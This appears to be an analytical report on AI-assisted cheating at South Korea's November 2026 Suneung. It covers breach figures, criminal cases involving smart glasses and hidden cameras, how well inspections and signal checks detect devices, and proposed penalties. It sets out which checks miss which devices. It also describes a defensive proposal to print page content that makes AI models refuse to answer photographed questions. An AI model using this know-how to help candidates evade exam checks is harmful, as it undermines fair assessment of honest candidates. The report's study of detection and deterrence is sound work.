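The ministry announced its first total, 98 candidates, on the evening of the exam. This covered only cases involving devices up to the end of the fourth of the five periods at 4:37 p.m., according to 김 (2026), in *교육부 "수능 부정행위자 98명…시험중 스마트기기 활용 5건"*. Emergency alerts had exposed 49 of these candidates, and staff had found another 44 by other means, including two by monitoring Wi-Fi signals. The other five were suspected of using a device during the exam, according to Jung (2026), in *98 CSAT test-takers caught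 in cheating crackdown*.

The next day the total was 111, made up of 54 candidates found through the alerts, 52 found by other means and the same five suspected of using a device. The ministry said the increase came from the fifth period and from further reports by test sites (권, 2026, *교육부 “수능 전자기기 부정행위 총 111건 적발”*). At least five of the 13 extra cases must have been reported late, because those five came from the third alert, sent at 2:57 p.m., well before the fourth period ended.

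The alert figures had already changed during exam day. That afternoon, Jung (2026), in *Tiny camera found on CSAT test-taker*, reported that 35 phones had been exposed, including 22 from the first alert. By evening, the first alert's figure had risen to 31.

The 474 isn't directly comparable with the 98 or the 111 because it includes breaches that didn't involve devices. The headline of 서 (2026), in *올해 수능 부정행위 지난해보다 70% 증가했다*, put the 98 beside the 474, so the count seems to have grown almost fivefold in a week. The closest match to the 98 and the 111 in the later figures is 163, the sum of 112 smart-device violations and 51 cases of possessing other electronic devices.

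Even that comparison is doubtful, because the early totals may have counted only smart devices, with the 51 other devices added afterwards. The 111 is almost exactly the number of smart-device violations in the later figures. The ministry described the 111 as covering both smart devices and other electronic devices, but that would mean 52 more cases were reported within five days. The first explanation seems more likely to me, but the ministry's published explanation doesn't settle it.

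None of these totals is final. A review committee was to decide the penalties, and all appeals were to be finished before candidates receive their scores on 11 December. The ministry is also keeping its tip-off centre open indefinitely and accepting reports about earlier exams, Pressian reported, so the totals for 2026 and previous years could still rise.

### What the 474 breaches were

The table compares the breaches recorded in the 2026 exam by 25 November with those in the 2025 exam. The 2026 figures and the yearly changes come from the ministry's report to the National Assembly, as cited in *감독 대폭 강화하자 올해 수능 부정행위 70% 급증…스마트기기 적발 3.6배 늘어* (장, 2026). Where the article does not state a 2025 figure, the table gives the 2026 figure minus the change.

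| Breach | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing answers after the bell | 102 | 127 | +25 |
| Breaking the fourth period's answer-sheet rules | 74 | 127 | +53 |
| Smart-device violations | 31 | 112 | +81 |
| Possessing other electronic devices | 53 | 51 | −2 |
| Other, such as ignoring a proctor's instructions | 19 | 57 | +38 |
| **Total** | **279** | **474** | **+195** |

About two thirds of the 2026 breaches did not involve a device. Filling in one last answer after the bell breaks the rules, but it has little in common with photographing the paper. The fourth period has its own rules because candidates take several subjects in turn, and changing answers for an earlier subject counts as misconduct. Some candidates presumably do this by mistake.

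IANS's English-language report *Exam misconduct cases in S. Korea rise 70 pc* (2026) gives a misleading picture of the increase. It states that late answers surged "from 25 cases last year", which would mean a rise of 102, more than in any other category. It would also mean that "other" breaches fell from 96 in 2025 to 57, but IANS itself reports that they rose by 38.

The Korean reports resolve the contradiction. Late answers rose *by* 25, from 102 to 127, and "other" breaches tripled from 19 to 57. *수능 스마트기기 부정행위 112건 적발...지난해보다 3.6배 늘어* (박, 2026) gives the same changes as 장, and with these figures the five categories add up to the 2025 total of 279. Smart devices were therefore the largest source of the increase, accounting for 81 of the 195 additional breaches.

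These numbers are small for an exam of this size. About one in 1,000 Suneung test-takers were caught breaking a rule, and about one in 4,400 were caught committing a smart-device violation. At least 838 of the 1,312 test sites had no recorded violations.

### Carrying a device and using it

The ministry's category of smart-device violations covers both carrying a device and using one. In its 20 November count, the ministry classed only five of the 111 candidates as having used a device. It had established that the other 106 had one with them.

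Candidates may carry a device without using it to cheat. At university essay exams on the weekend after the Suneung, staff with radio-frequency detectors found wireless earphones in some applicants' pockets, but the ministry said nobody had used them in the exam, according to iNews24. An official said the ministry would be cautious about taking away a candidate's early-admission place just for having a device at the Suneung.

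Some cases fall between forgetting a phone and using one. At a test site in Suwon, a city in Gyeonggi Province near Seoul, a cleaner found a candidate's phone in a toilet bin, switched off and wrapped in several sheets of tissue, Insight reported. The phone had clearly been hidden on purpose, so the candidate was very probably planning to use it or had already done so, but Insight reported no evidence of use. The authorities removed the candidate from the exam, and as of 24 November the school planned to ask the police to investigate.

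### The six criminal complaints

On 23 November the ministry said it would file criminal complaints against all five candidates suspected of using devices. Four days later, it told the National Assembly that six complaints had been filed that day. *올해 수능 부정행위 70% 급증, 스마트기기 적발 3.6배* (곽, 2026) lists the accusations.

| Accusation | Candidates | Was AI use alleged? |
|---|---|---|
| Photographing questions with a phone in a toilet | 3 | Not in the ministry's description |
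| Using a phone in the exam room | 1 | Not in the ministry's description |
| Photographing questions with a miniature camera | 1 | Suspected because of the equipment, not confirmed |
| Possessing smart glasses | 1 | Suspected, not confirmed |

The ministry did not explain where the sixth case came from. Its earlier list had two candidates using phones in toilets and a third photographing the paper in Seoul. The later list has three people photographing questions in toilets and one using a phone in the exam room. The extra case could be the one in the exam room or one of those in the toilets, depending on where the Seoul candidate took the photographs. It is probably not the case of the phone in the bin, because Insight reported that the ministry's complaints did not include that case and that the school had yet to refer it.

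#### The smart glasses in Cheonan

The candidate caught with smart glasses in Cheonan, a city south of Seoul, was a high school graduate in their 20s. The strongest evidence is what proctors noticed around the mathematics paper. According to Segye Ilbo, the candidate copied numbers onto the answer sheet without working anything out, touched the frame of the glasses and went to the toilet twice. Afterwards, the candidate pulled up a hood, slumped over the desk and hurriedly pushed something into a pocket. When a suspicious proctor asked for the glasses, the candidate calmly handed over an ordinary horn-rimmed pair.

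The two university cases in October also involved a second pair of glasses. This makes an innocent explanation unlikely, because someone who wore smart glasses by mistake would have no reason to hide them and produce another pair.

The test site reported the case to the police at about 1:56 p.m. The police questioned the candidate that day on suspicion of obstructing official duties by fraudulent means, the same offence they are investigating in the tax exam case. They let the candidate go home while they analysed the evidence and looked into whether anyone had helped, according to 서울신문's *스마트안경 이용한 20대 수능 수험생 적발… 경찰 조사 후 귀가·증거물 분석 예정* (2026). Wikitree reported that police were considering an arrest warrant, but about an hour later Newspim quoted them as saying they were not.

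According to another 서울신문 headline, the candidate admitted misconduct and said they had worn or used the smart glasses in the mathematics section. The Korean verb, "썼다", can mean either, so the headline alone doesn't show whether the candidate admitted getting answers through the glasses. The ministry later listed the case only as possession.

The missing working is suspicious because few people can do Suneung mathematics in their heads, though a candidate who had given up and was guessing would also leave the page blank. The answers could help distinguish cheating from guessing, because some questions require a whole number of up to three digits instead of a choice between options, and nobody could guess many of those correctly. If the candidate got most of them right without any working, an AI model or another person almost certainly supplied the answers, but this wouldn't show which.

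#### The camera in Yongin

In Yongin, another city in Gyeonggi, a proctor caught a candidate with a miniature camera and wireless earphones, also during the mathematics period. A spokesperson for the provincial education office told Jung that the camera was visible to the naked eye. The candidate's bag, outside the exam room, contained a tablet computer. Staff removed the candidate and handed the equipment to the police.

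Together, these devices could have been enough to cheat, with either an AI model or a friend supplying the answers. But having the equipment doesn't prove that the candidate got it to work. Even the tax exam's top scorer reportedly had his equipment fail in the accountant exam.

The ministry counted this as a case of actual use on 20 November, and in its complaint it accused the candidate of photographing questions. But on 24 November the police were still examining the devices to find out whether the candidate had used them in the exam, Insight reported.

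#### The phones in Seoul and Gyeonggi

Candidates in the phone cases used less equipment. At a second test site in Suwon, a candidate took the first-period Korean language paper into a toilet, where a proctor caught them using a smartphone. The ministry's first list included two candidates in Seoul, one who used a phone in a toilet and another who photographed the paper with a phone.

These cases have attracted less attention than the glasses and the camera, but the evidence of use is at least as good. The Suwon candidate had the questions at hand and was using a phone when the proctor arrived. An unmodified smartphone can also reach a chatbot, and its screen is easier to read than a display in a lens.

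### How many used AI?

On 23 November, iNews24 reported that nobody had confirmed whether any of the five candidates suspected of using devices had used AI. The ministry's description of the sixth complaint didn't mention AI either. Segye Ilbo called the Cheonan candidate an AI cheat in a headline, but as of 27 November, no candidate was confirmed to have used AI.

I would be surprised if none of the six had used AI. Someone who photographs a question during the exam needs an answer from somewhere, and a chatbot is now the easiest source. But a candidate might have sent the picture to a friend or searched the web instead, and a proctor could have intervened before any answer arrived.

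The police should be able to find out whether the candidate used AI in most of these cases. A phone or tablet may still hold the photographs, their timestamps and a chatbot conversation. If the candidate has deleted these, the company that runs the model may have a record of the upload. Glasses and cameras are harder to interpret on their own, because the pictures may have passed through another device that the police don't have.

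The number of people caught who had used a device could also be higher than six. A candidate whose phone sounded at 2:57 p.m. could have used it in a toilet that morning, and proctors would have recorded only that the candidate had it. On 20 November the ministry was still analysing what kinds of devices it had found and how candidates had broken the rules. The figures leave out anyone staff did not catch.

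### Did cheating rise?

장's headline linked the 70% increase in breaches to tighter supervision, while several other reports said the increase came "despite" it. 장's reading is more sensible, because the ministry's figures include only the people it caught, and it had just added thousands of staff and several new ways to catch them.

Better checks alone can greatly increase the number of candidates caught. Suppose 400 candidates carried a smart device in both years. If staff caught 8% of them in 2025 and 28% in 2026, the number caught would rise from 32 to 112, close to the actual figures, even though candidates' behaviour hadn't changed.

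The emergency alerts could explain much, but not all, of the rise in smart-device violations. They exposed 54 phones, equal to two thirds of the increase of 81. That share is probably an upper limit, because some of those phones might have been found anyway. Without the 54, there would still have been 58 violations, compared with 31 the year before.

Stricter enforcement may account for most of the rest. Breaches that didn't involve devices, such as writing after the bell, rose by 59%, from 195 to 311, and AI is very unlikely to have caused that rise. If stricter enforcement had also raised smart-device violations by 59%, there would have been about 49. Adding the 54 phones exposed by the alerts gives 103, close to the actual 112. This is a rough calculation, but it shows that a surge in cheating isn't needed to explain the figures.

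The number of breaches may have grown for other reasons. The government had introduced new rules on glasses, buttons, sleeves and stationery, so candidates had more to get wrong, which may partly explain why "other" breaches tripled. Proctors may also have reported minor breaches that they would have let pass in a year when cheating drew less attention. Slightly fewer people applied than in 2025, so a larger exam does not explain the increase.

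The number of ordinary electronic devices found fell from 53 to 51, which doesn't fit this account very well. If staff were searching harder for everything, that number should have risen too. Candidates may have taken more care after a week of warnings, or staff may have classified more items as smart devices. Phones were also much easier to find than devices like digital watches, because the alerts made them ring.

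More people may still have tried to cheat with devices in 2026. AI models were better than a year earlier, smart glasses were on sale in South Korea, and the top scorer's confession had shown that the method could work. But the warnings and the threat of prosecution gave candidates reasons not to try. The rise from 31 to 112 is good evidence that the new checks found more devices, but it is very little help in judging whether more candidates were cheating, and almost no help in estimating how many used AI.

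## Can inspections and signal checks catch this kind of cheating?

The checks at the November exam could find devices, especially phones, but most checks could not show whether a candidate had used one to cheat. None could show on the spot that an answer came from an AI model. The checks also risk flagging many honest candidates, because very few people bring in a camera or AI glasses.

*PEACE-TEST-PROTOCOL* (Kwon, 2026) divides this kind of cheating into four steps: bringing a device into the room, photographing the page, sending the picture out and getting an answer back. Inspections and metal detectors are used to find the device, and radio checks are used to find the transmission. The stickers over buttons were the only measure in the November rules that would have stopped a camera already in the room from photographing the page.

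### Looking at glasses

Proctors who inspect glasses look for signs of electronics, such as a thick frame, a camera opening or a lit display. The check takes seconds and needs no equipment, only the proctors' attention. Behaviour can also give a wearer away. In June, education offices told schools to watch for pupils who kept touching the arms of their glasses, Kim reported.

It works less well as the electronics shrink, and it covers only one kind of device. Jung reported in August that calculators with built-in cameras and generative AI were already on sale overseas, and that smart contact lenses were in development.

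I don't know of any measurements of how often proctors spot AI glasses or mistake ordinary glasses for them, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 275,000 candidates wear glasses, and 100 of them wear AI glasses. An inspection catches 70% of the AI glasses and wrongly flags 0.5% of the ordinary ones. Staff then check every flagged pair again, which confirms 90% of the AI glasses and clears 98% of the ordinary ones.

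| | AI glasses | Ordinary glasses | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn in the exam | 100 | 274,900 | – |
| Flagged by the inspection | 70 | about 1,375 | about 5% |
| Still flagged after the second check | 63 | about 27 | about 70% |

The inspection passes 99.5% of ordinary glasses, but about 19 of every 20 candidates it flags are innocent. The second check greatly reduces that share. However, it misses seven pairs of AI glasses that the inspection had caught, and it can't catch the 30 that the inspection missed.

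The Suneung had a second check of this kind. Each site had a smart-device specialist and could use the hotline for cases that were hard to judge, according to the Pakistani broadcaster Dunya News. With 1,312 sites, each specialist in the example would have about one false alarm to handle. But a second check helps only if it uses different evidence, such as what an inspector learns by holding and testing the glasses. An inspector who merely agrees that the frame is thick will repeat the proctor's mistake.

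Repeating the inspection in every period could increase false alarms. If each inspection had an independent 0.5% chance of flagging an ordinary pair of glasses, four inspections would flag about 5,460 honest candidates at least once. The true figure would probably be lower, because a pair that looks ordinary at 8:30 a.m. will usually look ordinary at 1 p.m. The reason to repeat the inspection is that candidates can change glasses, as the applicant at Yonsei did after passing the check in October.

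### What worries teachers

A false alarm can do a candidate considerable harm, though it has little effect on the exam system. One of the teachers Kim interviewed, at a high school in Busan, expected parents to ask why he had suspected their child and broken the child's concentration. Teachers also feared that parents would report them for emotional abuse. The Korean Federation of Teachers' Associations wanted legal protection for teachers who carry out the checks.

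Proctors face risks whether or not they intervene. In *'How could we possibly detect them?'* (Park, 2026), Paek Young-sun, an elementary school teacher, said that students whom proctors stop will say the proctors ruined their exam, and that some have sued. If a proctor ignores someone who seems to be cheating, people blame the teachers for lax supervision. Another teacher, a man in his 60s, said a proctor could do little without the student's cooperation. Giving the example of supervising female students, he said that forcing a search could get the proctor into trouble.

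Not all teachers wanted fewer checks. Huh Jin-man, who had taught for 25 years and was about to proctor the Suneung, worried that searches would unsettle students. But he thought proctors should still check, for the sake of the honest majority. He doubted that training would let proctors recognise AI devices straight away.

The ministry first responded in June, when an official told Kim that supervising exams under the existing ban on electronic devices should not be a significant burden. By October the ministry was promising training videos on how to tell AI glasses from ordinary ones and recognise suspicious behaviour, Jung reported. Secondary teachers launched a petition that month for extra inspection staff and clear rules on who is responsible when a candidate disputes a check.

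Under the exam rules, a proctor could treat a refusal to show glasses as misconduct and so did not have to use force. The rules did less to help an honest candidate who agreed to the check and then couldn't concentrate.

### Emergency alerts

Mobile networks broadcast emergency alerts to every compatible phone in an area without needing the phone numbers. A phone that is on and connected to the network sounds an alarm, so proctors can find hidden phones without a search.

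Signal checks found 54 of the 111 device cases in the ministry's count of 20 November, more than any other single method on the day, Newspim reported. They can't detect a phone that is off, or glasses or a camera with no mobile connection of their own, though they may detect the phone those devices rely on.

An alarm from a candidate's pocket almost always means there is a phone there, but it doesn't prove the candidate was using it to cheat. A phone that someone forgot to hand in makes the same noise. The method costs the exam authorities little because the alert system already exists. Most of the disruption falls on everyone else, because the alert sets off nearly every phone in the country, according to ABC News. Frequent use might also lead people to ignore earthquake warnings.

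### Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and other radio signals

Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices send out short packets of data that usually include an identifier. A scanner can list the devices it detects and the strength of each signal. According to Kwon, people who run these scans compare the signals with those in the same room when it was empty, and don't claim to detect every device.

A Wi-Fi and Bluetooth scanner can reveal glasses or earphones that are exchanging data with a phone. It misses anything that isn't transmitting, and it doesn't cover mobile networks. Blocking public Wi-Fi doesn't stop mobile connections either.

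Many false alarms would come from outside the room, since some schools stand right beside homes full of routers, televisions and phones. Inside the room, an honest candidate may have a Bluetooth hearing aid. Phone apps are unlikely to be a cheap solution. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of people's security questions to chatbots, includes a checklist for good answers about hidden cameras, which describes apps that use a phone's magnetic sensor as unreliable and prone to false positives.

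A radio-frequency detector covers more signals, because it measures radio energy across a range of frequencies without needing to read the packets. But it is hard to tell where the energy comes from. In open space, signal strength falls with the square of the distance, so the signal from a phone 20 metres away is a hundredth as strong as that from an identical phone 2 metres away. Walls, bodies and reflections make this pattern less regular. Staff have to set the alarm threshold low to catch weak devices in the room, but phones in the corridor will then trigger it.

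Then-minister Choi Kyo-jin explained the decision not to use radio detectors in 2026 by telling parliament on 7 October that differences between test environments could cause errors, Jung reported. Insight reported on 17 November that the ministry also thought thermal cameras would be hard to introduce that year. The objection to radio detectors seems reasonable for a rollout to 1,312 buildings in six weeks, but it's a weaker argument against testing them in a few schools first.

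An electronic device that is switched on gives off weak, unintended radio emissions from the currents in its circuits, even when it isn't transmitting. *SpyDir* (2026) uses these emissions to detect and locate hidden devices. Most earlier systems of this type could tell that a device was present but not exactly where. In an exam room, an alarm that can't separate one candidate from the next would put a whole row under suspicion. However, *SpyDir* is about spy devices in general, and an exam that permits calculators would have many innocent sources of emissions.

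None of the methods that look for communication can catch a device that doesn't communicate, either. A student told Park that AI can run on a chip inside a device without a network. This is still harder than using a remote model, because a small device has little memory and battery power. But smaller models are improving quickly.

### Metal detectors

A hand-held metal detector creates a changing magnetic field, which makes small electric currents flow in any metal nearby. The detector picks up the field those currents produce, so it can find a phone under clothing even when the phone is off. A tiny camera is harder to find because it contains much less metal.

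The detector responds to metal rather than electronics, so keys, belt buckles and underwired bras can set it off. It doesn't help much with glasses, since ordinary ones may also have metal frames and hinges, as a teacher in Cheongju told Jung. Each alarm leads to a search, which takes time and can embarrass the candidate.

The equipment is fairly cheap, but staff have to use it. HRDK had told test sites to have metal detectors for the first stage of the tax accountant exam and to use them if they suspected cheating, according to the news agency News1. The proctors' instructions didn't explain how to use them, and HRDK had no proper way to check whether anyone used them.

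### Jamming

A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that phones, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth use, so receivers can't pick out the real signal. Its big advantage over every check above is that it prevents communication without anyone having to find and accuse the people who attempt it.

China runs signal blockers at all test sites for its college entrance exam and flies drones to look for illegal transmissions, the news agency Newsis reported on 13 November. India and Algeria cut wireless networks near test sites during some exams. In a network cut, operators switch off the service rather than jam it with noise, but local residents lose their connection with either method.

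In South Korea, the ministry refuses to jam signals at the Suneung because of the Radio Waves Act. Asked on 16 November about amending the law, an education ministry official said the idea needed more thought and a range of tests, Newsis reported. One concern was how jamming would affect the response to an emergency inside the school.

The law already covers signal blockers used by state bodies. A 2024 draft decree under the Act set out how those bodies should compensate people for damaged property, lost business, injury and death caused by the blockers. Its stated purpose concerned blockers used against illegal drones. Parliament could presumably add exams to the permitted uses, but the state might then face compensation claims from people around more than a thousand schools.

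Jamming would also create noise that makes radio-frequency detectors nearly useless, and it would block emergency alerts to phones. It would not stop someone from using a device that runs its own AI model.

A gentler alternative would be a signal that tells camera glasses to stop recording. Researchers have proposed such systems for places where people expect privacy, but they remain concepts or prototypes. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that they depend on every manufacturer complying, because a device can ignore the signal.

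### Checking scores and answers afterwards

Statistical checks look for results that would be very unlikely without cheating. They cost little, don't disturb anyone during the exam, and work no matter which device the candidate used. The top scorer in the tax accountant exam attracted suspicion in this way, though from people who read his published marks rather than from HRDK.

Many such checks start from item response theory, which predicts how likely a person is to answer a question correctly. *Do great minds think alike?* (2024) gives the simplest version. If a person's skill is *s* and a question's difficulty is *d*, the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−(s−d)). The chance is 50% when skill equals difficulty, about 88% when skill is two units higher, and about 12% when it is two units lower.

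Suppose a candidate's other answers put their ability two units below the difficulty of each of eight hard questions. Their chance of getting all eight right would be about 1 in 25 million. Getting them all right would therefore suggest outside help or a leak. Checking for this pattern could catch someone who used AI only for a few hard questions.

The formula is much less useful against someone who used AI throughout, because a candidate who gets nearly everything right fits it as a person of very high skill. The AI's occasional mistakes may also look human. When Pyeon and colleagues tested models on the 2025 Suneung mathematics paper, the models did worst on the questions meant to be hard.

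Another check compares answer sheets, as the organisers of the TOEIC do. Shared wrong answers are stronger evidence of cheating than shared right ones. If a question has five options and the four wrong ones are equally tempting, two people who both miss it have a one-in-four chance of choosing the same wrong answer. The chance that they match on all ten of ten such questions is about one in a million. This would be strong evidence against two people who were already under suspicion. But 490,000 candidates make about 120 billion pairs, so a search through all of them would find many that match by chance. Chance matches are even more common in practice because the wrong options are rarely equally tempting.

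Matching wrong answers could suggest that two strangers used the same AI model, but this check was more promising when models made more mistakes. The best models now get full marks on the Suneung, and a perfect answer sheet looks the same whether or not the candidate cheated.

I know of no published test of inspections or signal checks at the Suneung or the tax accountant exam, so I can't estimate what share of AI users they would catch.

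The AI companies may hold better evidence than a score or a ringing phone, because their records could link an uploaded photograph of the exam paper to an account. Very few people could have sent such a photograph while the exam was still going on. The companies have agreed to help investigators with these records, but the records won't cover models that people run on their own computers.

### Research on wearable AI in exam rooms

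Some researchers think exam authorities can't stop this kind of cheating. A team at Deakin University in Australia argued in April 2026 that an unenforceable ban creates an "enforcement illusion", in which an institution keeps describing its exam room as free of AI without a reliable basis, according to Times Higher Education's *‘No defence’ against wearable AI in exams, researchers warn* (2026). Lead author Thomas Corbin also worried that staff would have to treat a Muslim student's head covering as suspicious or ask whether another student really needs hearing aids.

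The Deakin paper argues this without testing detection experimentally, and I think it goes too far if it means that checks are pointless. Checks turned up devices in November, and the risk of being caught presumably deterred some people. But the paper is right that an exam without incidents is not evidence that nobody used AI.

*SEOYUN* (2026) proposes making photographs of exam papers useless for cheating by adding content to the page that leads an AI model to refuse to answer. Later stages of the project are meant to test this with real glasses and check whether people can still read the page comfortably. The paper also warns against using a proposal to protect exams as a reason to suspect a candidate without evidence.

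In the same project, Kwon proposes printing exam papers that people can read only through glasses supplied by the exam authority. The letters and the background would reflect equally bright light with opposite circular polarisation, a difference that eyes and ordinary cameras barely detect, so the page would look grey to the naked eye. A filter in the glasses would block the light from the letters, making them look dark. Since everyone would have to wear these glasses, nobody could wear their own. Candidates who need a prescription would get lens inserts, and blind candidates would keep braille and audio papers.

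Kwon's results all come from calculations and simulations, and they show serious practical problems. The page would be a quarter as bright as plain paper with ideal parts, and about 15% as bright under more realistic assumptions. In the realistic case, desks would need roughly 2,000 lux of light instead of the 300 lux minimum for Korean classrooms. A printing misalignment of one degree would leak a few percent of the contrast to cameras sensitive to linear polarisation, and software could recover faint text by averaging many frames of video. Even with perfect alignment, a camera with a matching filter could read the page.

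Kwon also simulated a version that hides the text with special colours instead, using measurements from 151 people and 28 cameras. The text was visible to all of them.

### Which checks might have exposed the tax exam method?

Police say Han used a camera concealed in an everyday object, a phone hidden on his body, a laptop at home and a tiny display. The table shows how the Suneung's November checks might have worked against that equipment. It is speculative because police have not published the full method.

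| Check | Might it have exposed him? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting glasses | No | He confessed to a different device |
| Emergency alert | Quite likely, if sent during a paper | The phone had to be on and connected to send pictures |
| Blocking public Wi-Fi | Probably not | A mobile connection would still have worked |
| Monitoring Wi-Fi signals | Possibly | It depends on how his devices were linked |
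| Metal detector | Yes, if staff had swept him | A phone contains plenty of metal |
| Button stickers and sleeve checks | Possibly | It depends on where the camera was |
| Limits on stationery | Possibly | They could have removed the object that hid the camera |

The limits on stationery would be hard to copy in the tax exam because candidates need a calculator for the accounting papers, and his equipment reportedly included a rebuilt one. HRDK would have to inspect calculators or supply them.

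The rules for both the Suneung and the tax exam reserved metal detectors for people who behaved suspiciously. None of Han's four proctors noticed anything wrong, so under that rule they would not have used one.

Random sweeps would avoid that problem. If staff had swept a randomly chosen tenth of the candidates at each of the two stages, Han would have had about a 19% chance of being picked at least once. Random selection also doesn't imply that a candidate is suspected of cheating, which would address some of the teachers' concerns. Staff would still need a legal basis for searching people who have done nothing suspicious, and the ministry says there is none for the Suneung.

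## What is planned for future exams, and should the exams themselves change?

By 6 December 2026, South Korea had many plans for preventing AI cheating, but none of the proposed laws had passed. A ten-year ban from the Suneung for serious cheating had got furthest. The cases had also revived an older argument about whether the Suneung should remain a mostly multiple-choice exam.

### The bill for a ten-year ban

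The current ban lasts one year. CNA's *South Korea seeks criminal charges, 3-year exam ban for cheating* (2026) reported on 30 October that the government wanted to extend it to three years, and by 17 November the prime minister was proposing ten. The leader of the ruling Democratic Party promised legislation that day, according to The Korea Herald's *Ruling party leader says will push for 10-year exam ban* (2026). Han Jeong-ae, Baek Seung-ah and other lawmakers from the party introduced amendments to the Higher Education Act, iNews24 reported.

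The National Assembly's education committee passed the bill on 2 December, according to The Korea Herald's *Parliamentary committee passes bill imposing 10-yr ban for cheating* (2026). The legislation and judiciary committee still has to review it before the full Assembly votes. The table shows the penalties as described in 조's *수능 중대 부정행위 10년 응시 제한⋯교육위 소위 통과* (2026).

| Conduct | Result | Ban |
|---|---|---|
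| Using a device to photograph or send questions or answers, or to get help with an answer, including from AI | Void | 10 years |
| Sitting the exam for someone else, or leaking or using questions beforehand | Void | 10 years |
| Only possessing a communication device | Void | 1 year |
| Minor breaches, such as ignoring a proctor's instructions | Void | None |

Few of the candidates caught in November would face a ten-year ban under these rules. The ministry had filed criminal complaints against only six, and it listed one of them, the candidate with smart glasses in Cheonan, as a possession case. Unless the police can show that this candidate used the glasses to get answers, the ban would be one year. 박 (2026), in *AI 수능 부정 ‘10년 응시 제한’ 3주 내 입법해야 가능?*, named proof of intent as one of the main obstacles to the new penalty.

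The bill may be harsher on forgetful candidates than the existing rules. Under KICE's October notice, someone who carried a device without wearing it lost only that year's result. Under the bill, the same person would also be barred from the next exam.

The lightest penalty could create a loophole. A candidate who wears AI glasses and hands them over risks a ten-year penalty, but one who refuses a check might lose only that year's result if the authorities treat the refusal as ignoring an instruction. KICE's notice allowed proctors to treat refusal as serious misconduct, and the new law would need to keep that rule. A candidate in HRDK's fire-protection exam in Busan has already refused a check and left.

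The ten-year ban would start the year after the exam. Someone caught in November 2026 could next sit the Suneung in November 2037, when a candidate who is now 18 would be about 29. They could still get into university before then, because universities fill most places through early admission and some of those courses require no Suneung grades. The bill partly closes this gap by applying the same rules to universities' own entrance exams.

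The bill would apply from the exam of 19 November 2026. Its most contentious provision would also cover cheating in earlier exams, such as those of November 2024 and 2025, if the cheating came to light after that date. An education ministry official said that a clear legal basis and a precise definition of who was covered would considerably reduce the constitutional risk, iNews24 reported. The judiciary committee is to examine the issue.

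Applying the proposed ten-year penalty retroactively is easier to justify for the 2026 exam than for the earlier ones. The prime minister announced the plan two days before the 2026 exam, so candidates had at least some warning. Nobody had proposed the penalty when candidates cheated in 2024 and 2025, so it can't have influenced them.

### The other plans

Most of the other penalties also need legislation. The table gives the status of each plan in early December.

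| Plan | Status | New law needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Expel students whose Suneung cheating is discovered later, and restrict readmission | Government and ruling party agreed to pursue it | Yes |
| Make AI companies hand over records of requests for exam answers | Under review | Yes |
| Pay 100 million won (about $75,000) for reports of cheating | Under review | Probably |
| Ten-year ban and up to five years in prison for cheating in technical qualification exams | Announced by the labour ministry | Yes, at least for the prison term |
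| Ten-year ban from TOPIK, up from two years | Under consideration | Unclear |
| Metal and radio-frequency detectors at Suneung sites | Planned | Not to buy them, but the ministry says searching everyone would need a legal basis |
| Detection equipment and security cameras for qualification exams | Planned for the first half of 2027 | Probably not |
| Suneung papers that AI models can't read properly | Under study for November 2027 | Probably not |

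The five-year prison term is less tough than it looks, because the main offence police are investigating in the top scorer's case already carries up to five years. Jung (2026), in *Korea to raise ban for AI cheaters on licensing exams*, reported that the new term would be more than double the current limit for technical qualifications. It might mainly simplify prosecution, if prosecutors had to prove only the cheating and not that it deceived officials.

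The security cameras could make more of a difference. HRDK had no recordings to check when it first investigated the top scorer. Footage might not show a camera hidden in a calculator, but it would show a candidate repeatedly adjusting the calculator or looking at something else on the desk.

The labour ministry also plans to publish the top two candidates' scores in HRDK's exams, along with the average and spread of marks in each subject. Outsiders could then spot a score as extreme as the 100 in tax law without waiting for the top scorer to post it. But publication could also make the top two targets, as happened to the runner-up in the tax exam, whether or not they cheated. The top scorer in the 2026 law school entrance exam was found dead in November after allegations of cheating. The Korea Herald reported no finding that the allegations were true and gave no cause of death. Publishing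 only the score distributions would give outsiders most of the same information without singling out two people.

IANS reported the plan for metal and radio-frequency detectors at the Suneung but did not say when they would be used or how many there would be. The number matters because an average site had about 374 candidates in November. If each sweep took 30 seconds, screening everyone would take about three hours with one metal detector and about 19 minutes with ten.

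The government does not plan to send emergency alerts at the next Suneung, according to Wikitree, despite the number of phones that alerts exposed in November. Radio-frequency detectors could find some of the phones that an alert would expose.

The proposed AI-resistant exam paper would have to be readable to all candidates but confuse every AI model they might use, including models released after the paper is designed. A method that works against one company's model may not work against another's, so designers would need to test the paper on new models right up to the exam.

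Schools are changing faster than the national exams. The education ministry announced that high school pupils caught cheating with a smart device would get zero in every subject they took that day, not just the one they cheated in. Starting with the 2026 final exams, schools will also screen pupils with metal detectors, turn off Wi-Fi and encourage pupils to wear clothes without buttons, Jung reported.

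### Who is reviewing the system

President Lee called for an overhaul "from A to Z" the day after the Suneung (Yi, 2026, *President calls for sweeping overhaul of national testing system*). He told officials to study other countries' responses, new technology and proposals from experts and the public. After the education minister resigned two days later, Lee widened this into a review of how the country manages national exams and of the laws behind them.

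A government task force on national exams began on 24 November, and ministries are to check past exams for suspected cheating, Newspim reported. The education ministry has set up a six-person team to investigate the November Suneung and support its proctors, and what the team learns will go into the plan for the November 2027 exam, according to Newspim. 박 reported that on 3 December the personnel ministry convened a separate group for civil service exams and the ruling party's committee met for the first time. The committee plans to analyse abnormal scores and promote technology for detecting smart devices, according to 박.

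With this many groups involved, candidates could easily get new rules in instalments again, which was the main mistake in November. In *CSAT anti-cheating measures draw more ridicule than reassurance*, an opinion piece published the day before the exam, Jung (2026) argued that the authorities should have tested detection tools, rehearsed procedures and changed the law earlier. There is time to do that now. KICE announced its detailed plan for the 2026 exam on 30 June, so a similar timetable would leave more than six months to try detectors in real classrooms before finalising the rules.

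### Would heavier penalties deter anyone?

A longer ban most effectively deters people who think they will probably be caught. Suppose that getting away with cheating is worth *G* to a candidate, the loss from being punished is *L*, and the chance of being caught is *p*. A candidate who cared about nothing else would expect to gain from cheating whenever (1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *pL*, or *p* is below *G*/(*G* + *L*).

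For example, if a candidate valued a false high score as much as avoiding a three-year ban, a one-year ban would deter them only if they thought the chance of being caught was above 75%. With a ten-year ban, the threshold would fall to about 23%. The longer ban would therefore deter someone who expects a 50% chance of being caught, but deterring someone who expects a 5% chance would take a 57-year ban.

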